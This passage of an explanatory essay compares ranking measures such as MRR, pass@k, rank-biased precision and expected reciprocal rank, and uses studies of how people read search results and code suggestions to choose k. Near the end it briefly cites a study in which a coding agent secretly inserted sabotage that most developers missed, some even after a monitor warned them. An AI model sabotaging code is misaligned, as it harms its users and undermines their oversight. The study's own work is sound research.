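The series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + ... equals −ln(1 − x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Substituting x = 1 − p gives:

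expected reciprocal rank = −p ln(p) / (1 − p)

If samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, the expected reciprocal rank of the first correct sample is 0.256 at p = 0.1, 0.516 at p = 0.3 and 0.693 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.3, stopping after ten samples gives 0.514, almost the same value. This expectation depends only on p, so for a single problem it adds no information beyond pass@1.

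Over many problems, the expected MRR is the average of these values, and it can be computed directly from the pass@k curve with the weights in the first table. With ten samples per problem, it is 0.51 for model C, 0.40 for model E and 0.30 for model D. Pass@10 ranks the three models in the same order. Computing MRR from the order in which the samples arrived estimates the same quantity with more noise.

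MRR becomes informative once something sorts the samples. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026), a paper on generating code for hardware design, describes the aim of sorting as turning the potential in pass@k into accuracy on a single attempt. For a fixed set of K samples, sorting can't change the hit rate at K, which is also the highest MRR@K any order can reach. If each of ten samples is independently correct with probability p = 0.3, a random order gives an MRR@10 of 0.51 and a perfect order gives 0.97.

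*ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of ranking candidate programs on the 164 HumanEval problems. Each problem has about 200 programs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and about 500 tests written by the same model, some of them wrong. CodeT, an earlier method, groups programs that pass the same tests and ranks the groups. ACES-C, one of the paper's own methods, gives more weight to tests whose results agree with the ranking that the other tests produce.

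| Order of the programs | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.38% | 76.24% | 83.15% |
| CodeT | 78.05% | 78.05% | 78.30% |
| ACES-C | 82.93% | 82.93% | 82.93% |

For the random order, pass@k comes from the unbiased estimator. For the sorted lists, it is the hit rate at k.

Both methods have a much better pass@1 than the random order but a worse pass@5, much like models A and B. This is probably because programs with the same test results get the same score, so the first five programs in a sorted list tend to be right or wrong together, while five random programs are more varied.

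The published figures are close enough together to estimate MRR@5, which is about 0.74 for the random order, 0.78 for CodeT and 0.83 for ACES-C. A programmer who will run only the first program would do better to sort the list. One with reliable tests who can run five programs would do slightly better with five random ones than with the first five from ACES-C, even though ACES-C has the higher MRR.

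## How many candidates each measure assumes a person reads

A programmer who runs only the first program on a list needs a different measure from one who runs five. Researchers in information retrieval treat each measure as a description of how far a person reads down a list. Moffat, Thomas and Scholer (2013), in *Users Versus Models*, call this description a user model. Their simplest example is precision at k, which assumes the user reads exactly k candidates. The score is the fraction of those candidates that are correct.

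### Describing a reader

Carterette splits a user model into three parts: how a person moves through the list, what each candidate is worth to them, and how that worth adds up. Nearly all measures assume that the person starts at the top, reads one candidate at a time and stops somewhere. A candidate's worth may be all or nothing, or it may be graded.

The parts can vary separately. Suppose a developer reads three comments on a code change, and only the first two are correct. If a correct comment is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, the gain is 2 when the measure adds up the comments' worth, 0.67 when it takes the average, and 0 when it counts only the last comment. Carterette also describes measures that score the effort of reaching an answer instead of the gain.

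Moffat, Thomas and Scholer describe how people move down the list by giving each position i the chance that a person who has read candidate i goes on to candidate i + 1. Everyone reads the first candidate. The share of people who read a later candidate is the product of the chances at all the positions before it, and adding up the shares for all candidates gives the average number read.

Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2022), in *A Flexible Framework for Offline Effectiveness Metrics*, give an example with invented chances.

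| Position | Chance of going on | Share who read it | Share who stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.800 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.560 | 0.336 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.224 |

The third column adds up to 4.184, so these people read about 4.2 candidates on average. Any one of the last three columns determines the other two.

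### Measures with a cut-off

Hit rate at k assumes a person who is willing to read k candidates and no more, so the chance of continuing to the next candidate is 1 before position k and 0 at position k. Precision at k and fractional recall at k assume the same reader and differ only in how they add up the value of the candidates. If only the best candidate counts, the result is the best-of-k score.

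A graded best-of-k score assumes that a person reads all k candidates, since a later one may be better, and recognizes the best. The hit rate stays the same if the person stops at the first correct candidate, so they may read far fewer than k.

That number follows from the hit-rate curve. A person who stops at the first correct candidate reads candidate j + 1 only if none of the first j was correct, which happens on a share 1 − (hit rate at j) of instances. Adding up these shares gives:

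average number read = sum of (1 − hit rate at j) for j from 0 to k − 1

The hit rate at 0 is set to 0 because everyone reads the first candidate. At k = 5, a person reads an average of 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.6 candidates from model A and 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3.2 from model B.

| k | Comments read, A | Hit rate, A | Comments read, B | Hit rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
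| 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Model A takes less reading at k = 5 and more at k = 10, because a developer who gets no correct comment keeps reading to the cut-off. Less reading isn't always better, since the developer may still find no correct comment. Dividing the number of comments read by the hit rate gives the number read per correct comment found. At k = 3 this is 3.0 for model A and 4.3 for model B. At k = 5 it is 4.3 for A and 3.2 for B.

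The formula also gives approximate answers for published results. CORE reports four hit rates, which limit the possible values of the rates in between. A developer who stops at the reviewer's comment or after ten comments, whichever comes first, would therefore read between 6.8 and 7.6 comments on average.

### Two readers behind MRR

MRR fits two quite different accounts of the reader, and both give exactly the same number.

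One account of mean reciprocal rank (MRR) assumes a *determined reader*, who reads the list in order until the first correct candidate, however far down it is, and then stops. If that candidate is in position r, the reader has found one correct candidate by reading r, so the credit is 1/r. MRR is the average of this credit over instances.

The second account assumes a *mixed population*, in which people read different numbers of candidates. Half stop after one candidate, a sixth after two, a twelfth after three, and in general a share 1/(k(k + 1)) after exactly k. Weighting the hit rate at each k by these shares gives MRR, which is therefore the share of people who come across a correct candidate.

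Reciprocal rank matches a group of 60 people in which 30 stop after one candidate, ten after two, five after three, three after four and two after five, while the remaining ten read further. If the first correct candidate is in position 5, the two who stop there and the ten who read further reach it. They make up 12 of the 60 people, or one fifth, which is the reciprocal rank.

Half of the population reads the second candidate, a third reads the third, and a share 1/i reads candidate i. The average number read up to position K is therefore:

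1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K

The average reading length, 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K, is 2.93 for K = 10, 5.19 for K = 100 and 7.49 for K = 1,000. It grows without limit because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, the eight after them, and so on. MRR is a finite score, but its mixed population has no finite average reading length unless the list has an end. Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues therefore conclude that a measure based on this population needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10, a tenth of the people read all ten candidates.

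The two accounts imply very different things about model B, whose MRR is 0.357. If the MRR is a discount for effort, a determined reader reads 3.2 comments on average and always finds a correct one. If it is a success rate across a mixed population, people read 1.84 comments on average, assuming they stop at the first correct one, and only 36% find one. Which account is right depends on what people do, which the MRR doesn't measure.

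Authors sometimes choose MRR because they have in mind a reader who keeps reading until they find what they need. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) ranks sentences that a person could use to check a claim, and uses MRR as its main measure because it aims to minimize how many sentences the person must read. Since one sentence may not be enough to check a claim, the paper changes the formula. If the best possible ranking gives enough evidence after two sentences and the actual ranking does so after three, the score is 1 / (3 − 2 + 1) = 0.5.

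The change is reasonable for comparing rankings, but the score then depends on the extra reading, not the total. A claim that takes six sentences when five would be enough also scores 0.5, although the reader has twice as much to read.

### Averaging over all levels of patience

The shares 1/(k(k + 1)) look arbitrary, but Carterette derives them from a simple assumption. Suppose each person has a fixed chance θ of stopping after any candidate. An impatient person has a θ near 1 and a patient person has a θ near 0. The probability that a person stops after exactly k candidates is the probability of going on k − 1 times and then stopping:

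(1 − θ)^(k − 1) × θ

A researcher who doesn't want to commit to one level of patience could calculate this for many values of θ and average the results. Carterette takes this to the limit and averages over all values between 0 and 1, giving each the same weight. If u = 1 − θ, the expression becomes u^(k − 1) − u^k, and its integral from 0 to 1 is:

1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 1 / (k(k + 1))

For k = 1 this is the average of θ itself, which is 1/2.

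The derivation also shows why the average number of candidates read is infinite. A person with stopping chance θ reads 1/θ candidates on average. Half of the population has a θ above 0.5 and averages fewer than two, but one person in a hundred has a θ below 0.01 and averages more than a hundred. The few people with a θ even closer to 0 read so many that they make the overall average infinite.

In this population, a person who has read candidate i has an i / (i + 1) chance of reading the next one. That chance is 50% after the first candidate, 67% after the second and 90% after the ninth. It rises because impatient people stop early, not because anyone becomes more patient.

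Giving every θ the same weight is a substantive assumption, though it may seem neutral. If the average number of candidates a person reads, 1/θ, were instead spread evenly between 1 and 10, only 26% of people would stop after the first candidate, rather than half. MRR's heavy emphasis on first place would then be hard to justify.

Carterette interprets discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a widely used measure for graded results, in a similar way. DCG divides the worth of the candidate in position k by log2(k + 1). Carterette takes 1 / log2(k + 1) to be the share of people who read candidate k, and each person's gain to be the total worth of what they have read. These people are more patient than MRR's mixed population. They read 4.54 of the first ten candidates on average, and 29% of them reach the tenth.

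### Readers who give up

Moffat, Thomas and Scholer object that reciprocal rank doesn't allow for a person who gives up before finding an answer. This is true of the determined reader, who would read every comment on the two code changes where model A has no correct one. Scoring those changes as 0 is a convention that this account of the reader doesn't explain. People in the mixed population do give up, but they decide how far to read without regard to what they have seen.

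Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Web Search with a Bejeweled Player Model*, distinguish the measures by whether benefit or effort makes the reader stop. Under reciprocal rank, the reader stops only on finding a perfect result, and under precision at k, only after a fixed amount of effort. They give two examples from a user study. One person looking for ice-breaking games clicked four results, rated all of them highly useful and finished highly satisfied. Another, researching fixed-gear bicycles, issued seven queries, clicked eight results, rated only one fairly useful, and left after a useless one. Zhang and colleagues infer that the first person had found enough and the second had run out of patience.

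The Bejeweled Player Model sets one limit on how many correct candidates a person wants and another on how many candidates they will read, and the person stops on reaching either limit. If the person wants one correct candidate and will read at most k, they stop at the first correct candidate or at position k, whichever comes first.

#### Rank-biased precision

Rank-biased precision lets people give up at any point. After every candidate, a person goes on with a fixed probability p, so candidate i has a share p^(i − 1) of readers and the average number read is 1 / (1 − p). That is 2 candidates for p = 0.5, 5 for p = 0.8 and 20 for p = 0.95. The score is:

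(1 − p) × (sum of p^(i − 1) over the positions i of all correct candidates)

Rank-biased precision is the number of correct candidates people find per candidate they read. Carterette notes that it is also the probability that the last candidate a person reads is correct. A list whose only correct candidate is at the top scores just 0.2 at p = 0.8, where p is the probability that a person goes on to the next candidate. The same list has a reciprocal rank of 1, so rank-biased precision and MRR are not directly comparable.

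The next table compares the readers on a list of ten candidates, assuming that they don't stop on finding a correct one.

| Reader | Reach candidate 2 | Reach candidate 5 | Reach candidate 10 | Average number read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at 10, best-of-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| MRR@10, mixed population | 50% | 20% | 10% | 2.93 |
| Rank-biased precision, p = 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 0.2% | 2.00 |
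| Rank-biased precision, p = 0.8 | 80% | 41% | 13% | 4.46 |
| Rank-biased precision, p = 0.95 | 95% | 81% | 63% | 8.03 |

One weakness of rank-biased precision is that it assumes a person is as likely to keep reading after a correct candidate as after a wrong one, and as likely at position 100 as at position 1. Moffat, Thomas and Scholer call it "stateless" for this reason.

Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues suggest a variant that may suit web search. It credits the same readers with the best candidate they have seen. When candidates are either right or wrong, the score of an instance is p^(r − 1), the chance that a person reaches the first correct candidate, in position r. On this measure model A scores 0.6 at any p. Model B scores 0.29 at p = 0.5 and 0.63 at p = 0.8, and it overtakes model A at p = 0.78. Model B is therefore the better tool if developers who find nothing useful would read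 more than about 4.5 comments on average before giving up. A team could check this threshold against its own records, unlike a narrow lead in MRR.

#### INST

Moffat, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *INST*, explain a measure whose readers respond to what they find and can also quit at any position. It has one setting, T, the number of useful results that a person expects to need. The chance of going on after candidate i is:

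((i + T + Ti − 1) / (i + T + Ti))²

Here Ti is how many of the T results the person still needs after reading candidate i. For a person who needs one result, the chance of reading another candidate is 44% if the first is wrong and 25% if it is correct. After two wrong candidates the chance rises to 56%, on the assumption that people who have already put in effort are more likely to continue. If no candidate is correct, a person who needs one result reads about 2.6 candidates on average, and a person who needs three reads about 6.5.

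INST models reading behavior more plausibly than reciprocal rank does, but it is harder to calculate and explain. How far each person reads depends on the judgments of all earlier candidates, and judges may have to assess many more candidates because INST assumes that some people read far down the list. For T = 3, an evaluator may need judgments down to position 105 to know the score to within 0.05, compared with position 19 for rank-biased precision with the same average reading length.

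#### Expected reciprocal rank

*Expected reciprocal rank*, or ERR, drops the assumption that a candidate either satisfies everyone or satisfies nobody. *Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance* (2009) defines it as the expected reciprocal of the time a person takes to find a relevant result. A candidate with a higher grade has a higher probability R of satisfying the person, who stops once satisfied and otherwise reads on. The score adds up, over all positions i:

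(1/i) × R(i) × (probability that no earlier candidate satisfied the person)

If a partially accurate comment with R = 0.25 comes first and a fully accurate one with R = 0.75 comes second, ERR is 0.25 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) × 0.75 = 0.53. Unlike reciprocal rank, ERR doesn't require deciding whether a partially accurate comment counts as correct.

ERR answers the objection only in part. It allows for people who pass over a fairly good candidate, but it assumes that nobody gives up out of impatience, so people read until a candidate satisfies them or the list ends. If candidates are simply right or wrong, and a right one always satisfies, ERR equals reciprocal rank, as Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues note.

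The values of R usually come from the formula (2^g − 1) / 2^G, where g is the candidate's grade and G is the highest grade. Logachev, Grauer and Serdyukov (2012), in *Tuning Parameters of the Expected Reciprocal Rank*, estimated them from people's behavior instead. In a controlled experiment, 40 paid participants read search results one at a time and said after each whether they had found what they needed, had grown tired or would continue. The researchers used only the decision about the first result. They also analyzed about 182 million search sessions and counted a person as satisfied if they clicked the first result, clicked nothing below it, and didn't enter a new query within 30 seconds.

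| Grade of the result | Usual formula | Paid participants | Search logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Excellent | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Good | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Fair | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

These differences can change which list scores higher. For example, one list might have two excellent results, and another a perfect result followed by a bad one. With the usual values, the second list scores higher, 0.94 to 0.56. With the values from the paid participants, the first list scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. With the values from the search logs, the second list scores higher again, 0.63 to 0.50.

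## How many suggestions people inspect, and how to choose k

Researchers often justify a cut-off with a guess about how far people read. Lutu, Poesina and Ionescu (2026), in *VQPP*, score video search by whether the right video is among the first ten results, which they equate with a "typical user's attention window". They cite no evidence for choosing ten. Ten is plausible for web search, where a results page has usually held ten links, but researchers who watched people reading lists found that how far they read varies with the person, the screen and the quality of the list.

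### Web search

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 students who used Google to answer ten questions, and got usable recordings from 29. For half of the questions the students had to find a particular web page, and for the other half a fact.

The students looked at the first two results almost equally often, and less often at each result after that. Attention fell sharply after the sixth or seventh result, because only the first five or six fitted on the screen without scrolling. Students who scrolled looked at results 7 to 10 about equally often. Few went past the tenth result, which was the last on the page.

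On average, people read results from the top down, but not as strictly as most measures assume. Of those who clicked the first result, 57% had already looked at the second, 30% at the third and 17% at the fourth. Those who clicked the fifth result had looked at an average of only about 2.6 of the four above it. The eye tracker missed some views, so the true figures are probably a little higher.

In a second experiment, with 16 usable recordings, some students unknowingly received Google's results in reverse order. They looked at significantly more results than students who saw the normal order. They also clicked less often (0.64 times per query instead of 0.80) and further down the list (at an average position of 4.03 instead of 2.66). People therefore read further when the top of the list is poor, so a reading depth measured with one search engine may not hold for a better or worse one.

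Click logs cover far more people but record much less about each. *Click-based evidence for decaying weight distributions in search effectiveness metrics* (Zhang, Park and Moffat, 2009) used a month of records from Microsoft's MSN search engine in 2006, with about 5 million sessions and 12 million clicks. More than 99% of the clicks were on the first ten results. Of the queries that led to any click, only 0.4% had their last click beyond the first page.

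A log doesn't record which results people read without clicking, so Zhang, Park and Moffat inferred it. They assumed that a person who clicks a result has seen everything above it, and used the usual gaps between clicks to estimate how far the person looked below the last one. Among reader models that depend only on position, the one behind rank-biased precision fitted this estimate best. But the eye-tracking results show that people skip results above the one they click, so the method probably overestimates how much they read there.

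Moffat and colleagues also tested their own model of how people read search results, in which each person has some chance of continuing after each result. They tracked the eyes of 34 students and staff at the Australian National University, who searched until they felt they had enough useful pages for each task.

Averaged over people and queries, the chance of continuing to the next result was about 0.75 at every position, which would mean about four results per query. This average is too low because many of the estimates behind it came from only a few looks, and the researchers' correction for small samples pulls such estimates toward one half. For example, two continuations out of two count as 0.75. Fitting a single value to all the looks together gave 0.93, or about 14 looks per query.

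The gap between four and fourteen also raises the question of what counts as reading a result. Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, in *Modeling Decision Points in User Search Behavior*, analyzed the same recordings in 2014 and separated quick glances from proper examination. Over 208 queries they counted:

| Action | Total | Per query |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a result, however briefly | 2,872 | 13.8 |
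| Examine its summary | 931 | 4.5 |
| Open the page | 301 | 1.4 |

People often looked back at results they had already seen, so the 13.8 looks cover fewer than 13.8 different results. Of the three numbers, 4.5 best suits a measure that treats a candidate as read once a person has judged it. People went on to examine another summary after 78% of examinations. There is no evidence that developers read review comments with the same persistence, but if they did, models A and B would be almost exactly tied on the measure that credits the best candidate seen, because B overtakes A there at a persistence of 0.78.

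An average also hides large differences between people. In the statistical model that Moffat and colleagues fitted, the chance of going on after the first result ranged from 0.57 for the least persistent person to 0.99 for the most persistent. People's odds of continuing also fell as they found useful pages, and were down by two thirds once they had as many as they had expected to need. Many people stopped at result 7, the last one visible without scrolling, or result 10, the last on the page.

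None of the three simple reader models described the recordings well. The best was the one in which people respond only to whether the current result is useful, as in reciprocal rank. It did slightly better than a model with a constant chance of continuing to the next result, and a model based only on position did worst. All three were far behind the fitted model, which accounted for differences between people and for their progress toward their goal.

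### Ranked lists of suspicious code

Programmers use a similar list to look for bugs. A fault-localization tool runs a program's tests, records which lines of code run in the failing tests and which in the passing ones, and ranks the lines by how suspicious they are. Researchers usually score these tools by the faulty line's position in the ranking, assuming that a programmer will read down to that line and recognize the fault.

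Parnin and Orso's 2011 paper *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* tested this assumption with 34 graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry. Each student had 30 minutes to find and fix a bug in a Tetris game and another 30 minutes for a bug in NanoXML, a library for reading XML files. The list came from a ranking method called Tarantula, and clicking an entry opened that line of code.

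The students didn't read the list in order. In 37% of their moves they jumped more than one position, and the average jump skipped ten positions. Each student also changed direction about ten times. Many said they scanned for a line that fitted their theory of the bug, or skipped lines that looked irrelevant.

Parnin and Orso then moved the faulty line for some of the students, from position 7 to 35 in Tetris and from position 83 to 16 in NanoXML. The Tetris change would lower the hit rate at 10 from 1 to 0, and the NanoXML change would raise the reciprocal rank fivefold. Neither change significantly affected how long the students took. They averaged 12 minutes 36 seconds with the worse Tetris list, against 10 minutes 12 seconds with the original. They were also slower with the better NanoXML list, averaging 18:30 against 15:12.

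This comparison included only ten students, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The study also covered only two bugs in small programs, and none of the participants were full-time professionals. Parnin and Orso's explanation is still convincing. Four students with the worse Tetris list visited another line, at position 3, in the same function as the bug. They used the list to find a place to start, and any nearby line would do. Such a line doesn't improve a list's score under a measure that counts only the faulty line.

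Several students gave up on the NanoXML list because it contained too many false leads. Wrong candidates don't lower the hit rate, but they can make people stop using the tool.

### Several answers from AI systems

The available studies suggest that people who use AI systems work with only a few answers at a time, even though they can get as many as they want. In a survey of 383 people with an average age of 24, *LLMartini* (2025) found that 93% used two or more language models at the same time, and 65% of those used exactly two (about 60% of all respondents). The survey doesn't show how often they put the same question to both, so two is only a rough guide to how many answers people compare.

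For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents (AI systems that write and test code on their own) at once. Eight said they usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. One developer handed small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud, but the most any of the others had supervised at once was eight. All 14 worked at one research organization and had volunteered as experienced users, so most developers probably run fewer.

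The sessions worked on different tasks. A developer who instead gave the same task to three agents would have to read three solutions and keep only one. The interviews show how many agents people can supervise, which is probably an upper limit on how many competing solutions they would study closely.

Reading code takes much longer than generating it. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At that speed, one 300-line solution takes 7.5 to 15 minutes to read, and ten take 75 to 150. Hardly anyone would read all ten, but pass@10 may still be useful if tests can choose among them.

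In code completion, by contrast, the editor usually shows one suggestion at the cursor. For this reason, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) used only k = 1 in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, although other researchers have reported pass@k for k up to a million. When the interface shows only one candidate, scores at higher k don't reflect what the user sees.

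### Whether people recognize the right candidate

The hit rate and the best-of-k score assume that a person who reaches the right candidate will recognize it. In the debugging study, ten students clicked on the faulty line in the list, but nine of them kept using the tool, for another ten minutes on average. Parnin and Orso conclude that programmers also needed the line's context, such as the values of variables when it ran.

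People can also prefer the wrong candidate because of its position. Joachims and colleagues asked judges which search results looked most promising, without showing them the original order, and compared the judgments with the students' clicks on the first two results. The table counts cases where a student clicked only one of the two. It includes both the normal order and a version where the researchers had secretly swapped them.

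| Judges' verdict | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First result more promising | 34 | 2 |
| Second result more promising | 15 | 9 |

When the second result was better, students still chose the first in 15 of 24 cases, even though they usually looked at both. Joachims and colleagues attribute this to trust in Google's ranking. The sample is small, but judges disagree in only 10% to 18% of cases, which is too little to explain the pattern. A correct candidate in second place can therefore be missed because some people never reach it and others see it but choose the one above.

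Programmers judge candidates better when they can compare them with a correct answer, although they still make mistakes. Dibia and colleagues showed 49 professional programmers HumanEval problems with their tests, a model-written program and a correct one, and asked whether the two programs did the same thing. The programmers' judgments had a correlation of 0.66 with the test results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, in which the model's program passed the tests but looked unlike the correct one, or looked like it and failed. Ordinary cases are probably easier to judge, but users don't usually have a correct program for comparison.

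Some questions don't have an answer that people can check on sight. In a pilot described in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), ten people chose between two directions for future research, one recommended by an author and one decoy. They picked the author's direction in 58 of 95 choices (61%), where guessing would give about 50%. The author's direction isn't necessarily the better one, so the other 37 choices may reflect reasonable disagreement as well as failures of recognition. Still, a hit rate that counts the author's direction as correct would greatly overstate how often people end up with it.

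People may also not check at all. Long and colleagues cite a study in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that had secretly inserted sabotage into the code, and 94% of them didn't notice it. Even when a monitor showed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed the code. The sabotage was meant to be hard to spot, so the 94% doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes.

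These studies differ too much to give a single rate at which people recognize a correct suggestion, but in each of them the hit rate is an upper limit on how often a person gets a useful result from a list. If developers recognized a correct comment 80% of the time, CORE's hit rate of 0.482 at k = 10 would give them a useful result for at most 39% of code changes.

### A cost rule for k

Instead of guessing how far people read, a team can work out how far reading is worth their time. Suppose a right candidate is worth V, reading one candidate costs c, and the person stops at the first right one. Both amounts can be in minutes. After several wrong candidates, the time already spent is gone whatever the person does next, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Reading one more costs c for certain and gains V with probability h, where h is the chance that the next candidate is right *given that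 all the earlier ones were wrong*. It therefore pays to read on while:

h > c / V

On the hit-rate curve, h at position j is the rise in the hit rate from j − 1 to j divided by 1 − (hit rate at j − 1), the share of instances with no right candidate in the first j − 1 positions.

Siow and colleagues reported CORE's hit rates at only four cut-offs, so the calculation has to assume that h is the same at every position between two consecutive cut-offs. For 88.7% of code changes, the first comment is not the right one, and for 75.3%, none of the first three is. The chances of failure at positions 2 and 3 must therefore multiply to 0.753 / 0.887 = 0.849. Because the two are assumed equal, each is √0.849 = 0.921, and h is 7.9%.

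| Position | Share of all changes with the right comment here | Chance it is right, if earlier ones were wrong | Reading pays if a right comment is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 9 readings |
| 2–3 | 6.7% each | 7.9% | 13 readings |
| 4–5 | 4.3% each | 5.9% | 17 readings |
| 6–10 | 3.0% each | 4.9% | 20 readings |

The last column is 1 / h, the value of V / c at which reading a comment saves as much time as it takes, on average. If reading and checking a comment takes 30 seconds and a right one saves eight minutes, V / c is 16 and c / V is 6.25%, so a developer should read three comments and stop. If a right comment saved only four minutes, the developer shouldn't read any of them.

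The total saving per code change confirms this. It is V times the hit rate, minus c times the average number of comments read.

| k | Average number read | Time saved by right comments | Time spent reading | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 54 s | 30 s | 24 s |
| 3 | 2.7 | 119 s | 81 s | 37 s |
| 5 | 4.2 | 160 s | 125 s | 35 s |
| 10 | 7.2 | 231 s | 216 s | 16 s |

The hit rate is highest at k = 10, but the developer gains most at k = 3. Stopping at five instead of three reduces that gain by only about two seconds per change, so a rough estimate of V and c is often good enough.

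The rule also shows when a list has no natural place to stop. DeepMem, the older tool that Siow and colleagues rebuilt, had hit rates of 0.021, 0.065, 0.108 and 0.208 at k = 1, 3, 5 and 10. The chance h stays between 2.1% and 2.4% all the way down the list, almost the same as for a random order of 50 comments. Given the times above, none of these comments is worth reading, although a recall at 10 of 0.208 might look respectable on its own.

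#### Lists that get better further down

The simple rule can stop a person too early if h rises further down the list. Model B never ranks a correct comment first, so h is 0 at position 1 and a developer following the rule would not start reading. A developer who keeps reading always finds a correct comment, after 3.2 comments on average, so model B's list is worth reading whenever a correct comment is worth more than the effort of reading 3.2 comments.

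For such lists, the person has to look further ahead and continue if the expected gain from stopping at any later position exceeds the expected effort of reaching it. For CORE, the estimated h falls steadily over the first ten positions, so looking further ahead doesn't change the decision. The published data can't be used in this way beyond position 10, because every list of 50 included the right comment, which no real tool can guarantee.

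#### Random samples

For random samples that the user can test, the rule gives a different answer for each of the three models with a pass@1 of 0.3. Model C has a 30% chance of success on every attempt, however many have failed, so if the first attempt is worth making, so is every later one until one succeeds. If Model D fails a problem once, it always fails that problem, so a second attempt is never worthwhile.

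Model E is in between, because each failure is evidence that the problem is a hard one. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the chance that attempt j succeeds after j − 1 failures is:

h = α / (α + β + j − 1) = 0.3 / j

The chance of success is 30% for the first attempt, 15% for the second, 10% for the third and 3% for the tenth. If an attempt costs 4% of what a solution is worth, the user should stop after the seventh, because the chance falls from 4.3% on the seventh attempt to 3.75% on the eighth. Pass@100 would be of little use to this user.

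#### Readers that take in the whole list

The calculation changes if the reader takes in all k candidates before deciding. Some people do this with answers side by side. Language models usually do it too when they answer questions from retrieved documents, because the system puts all k documents into one input. Finding the right candidate early then saves nothing, so the relevant number is the plain rise in the hit rate from one position to the next, not the rise as a share of the instances still unsolved. Candidate k is worth including while:

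(hit rate at k) − (hit rate at k − 1) > c / V

The second column of the first table shows these increases for CORE. If c / V is 5%, a reader who stops at the first correct comment should be willing to read up to five, while a reader who always reads the whole list should be given three.

For a machine reader, c is the cost of processing one more document rather than a person's time. It is usually tiny compared with V, so the best k can be far larger than any person would tolerate. A more likely limit is that the extra documents start to mislead the model, and the only way to find that point is to test the model's answers at several values of k. A test suite that checks generated programs is also a machine reader, but the original rule applies because the suite runs the programs one by one and can stop at the first success.

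#### A related rule from animal foraging

Azzopardi, Thomas and Craswell (2018), in *Measuring the Utility of Search Engine Result Pages*, use a similar idea from the study of how animals look for food. An animal should leave a berry patch when the patch yields less per minute than the animal could expect elsewhere, and a searcher should leave a page of results when the rate of gain falls below what they will tolerate. The paper's measure also treats people as more likely to stop as they approach the amount of information they wanted. On 1,000 popular queries from a major search engine, the measure matched the time people spent and the position where they stopped better than common measures did.

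Their reader compares the tolerated rate with the average gain per unit of time so far, while the cost rule uses the chance that the next candidate is right. A person can sense the average so far, which may be why it describes behavior well. The cost rule is better suited to a designer who has the hit-rate curve and must decide how many candidates to show. The foraging idea also suggests that c should include whatever else the person could have done with the time.

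### What the cost rule leaves out

The rule assumes that reading a wrong candidate costs only time. But a person may accept it, and the damage can exceed the value of a right one. Suppose the person recognizes a right candidate with probability s, accepts a wrong one with probability f, and suffers harm D after doing so. Reading the next candidate then pays only if:

h × s × V > c + (1 − h) × f × D

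Suppose the developer who should read three of CORE's comments always recognizes a right comment but accepts one wrong comment in twenty. If accepting a wrong comment does as much harm as a right one does good, h must exceed 10.7% instead of 6.25%. Only the first comment qualifies, so the best k falls from three to one. This calculation still leaves out the smaller loss that occurs when a person accepts a wrong comment and so misses a right one further down.

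Longer outputs take longer to read, so c should be estimated for each output. People may also skim long outputs, which lowers s and raises f. Shortening or summarizing suggestions may therefore justify a larger k even if the ranking doesn't improve, provided that people can still judge the suggestions from the short versions.

The rule also treats every candidate as either right or worthless. In Dibia and colleagues' study, programmers rated 42% of the programs that failed their tests as at least somewhat useful, because a small change would repair them. The correlation between a program's perceived value and the effort needed to fix it was 0.94, stronger than the 0.87 between value and accuracy. Near-misses like these make reading the candidates more worthwhile than the hit rate implies. Similarly, only the reviewer's own comment counted as right in CORE, so its h is probably too low for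 a developer who would welcome any good comment.

Some people need more than one right candidate. A developer who wants to fix all four defects in a code change shouldn't stop after finding the first. For them, h must be the chance that the next comment points out a new defect. Another report of a defect they already know about counts as wrong, even though a judge would mark it correct.

Finally, each list affects how people read the next one. The students who gave up on the NanoXML list stopped after a run of bad suggestions, although the faulty line was further down. A tenth comment with a 5% chance of being right may be worth showing on one code change and still do harm if developers start ignoring the tool after seeing the nine wrong ones before it. The hit-rate curve doesn't capture this effect, but a team can measure it by showing different groups of developers three, five or ten comments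 for several weeks and recording which comments they open, which they act on and whether they keep using the tool.

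## When results reported at k can be compared

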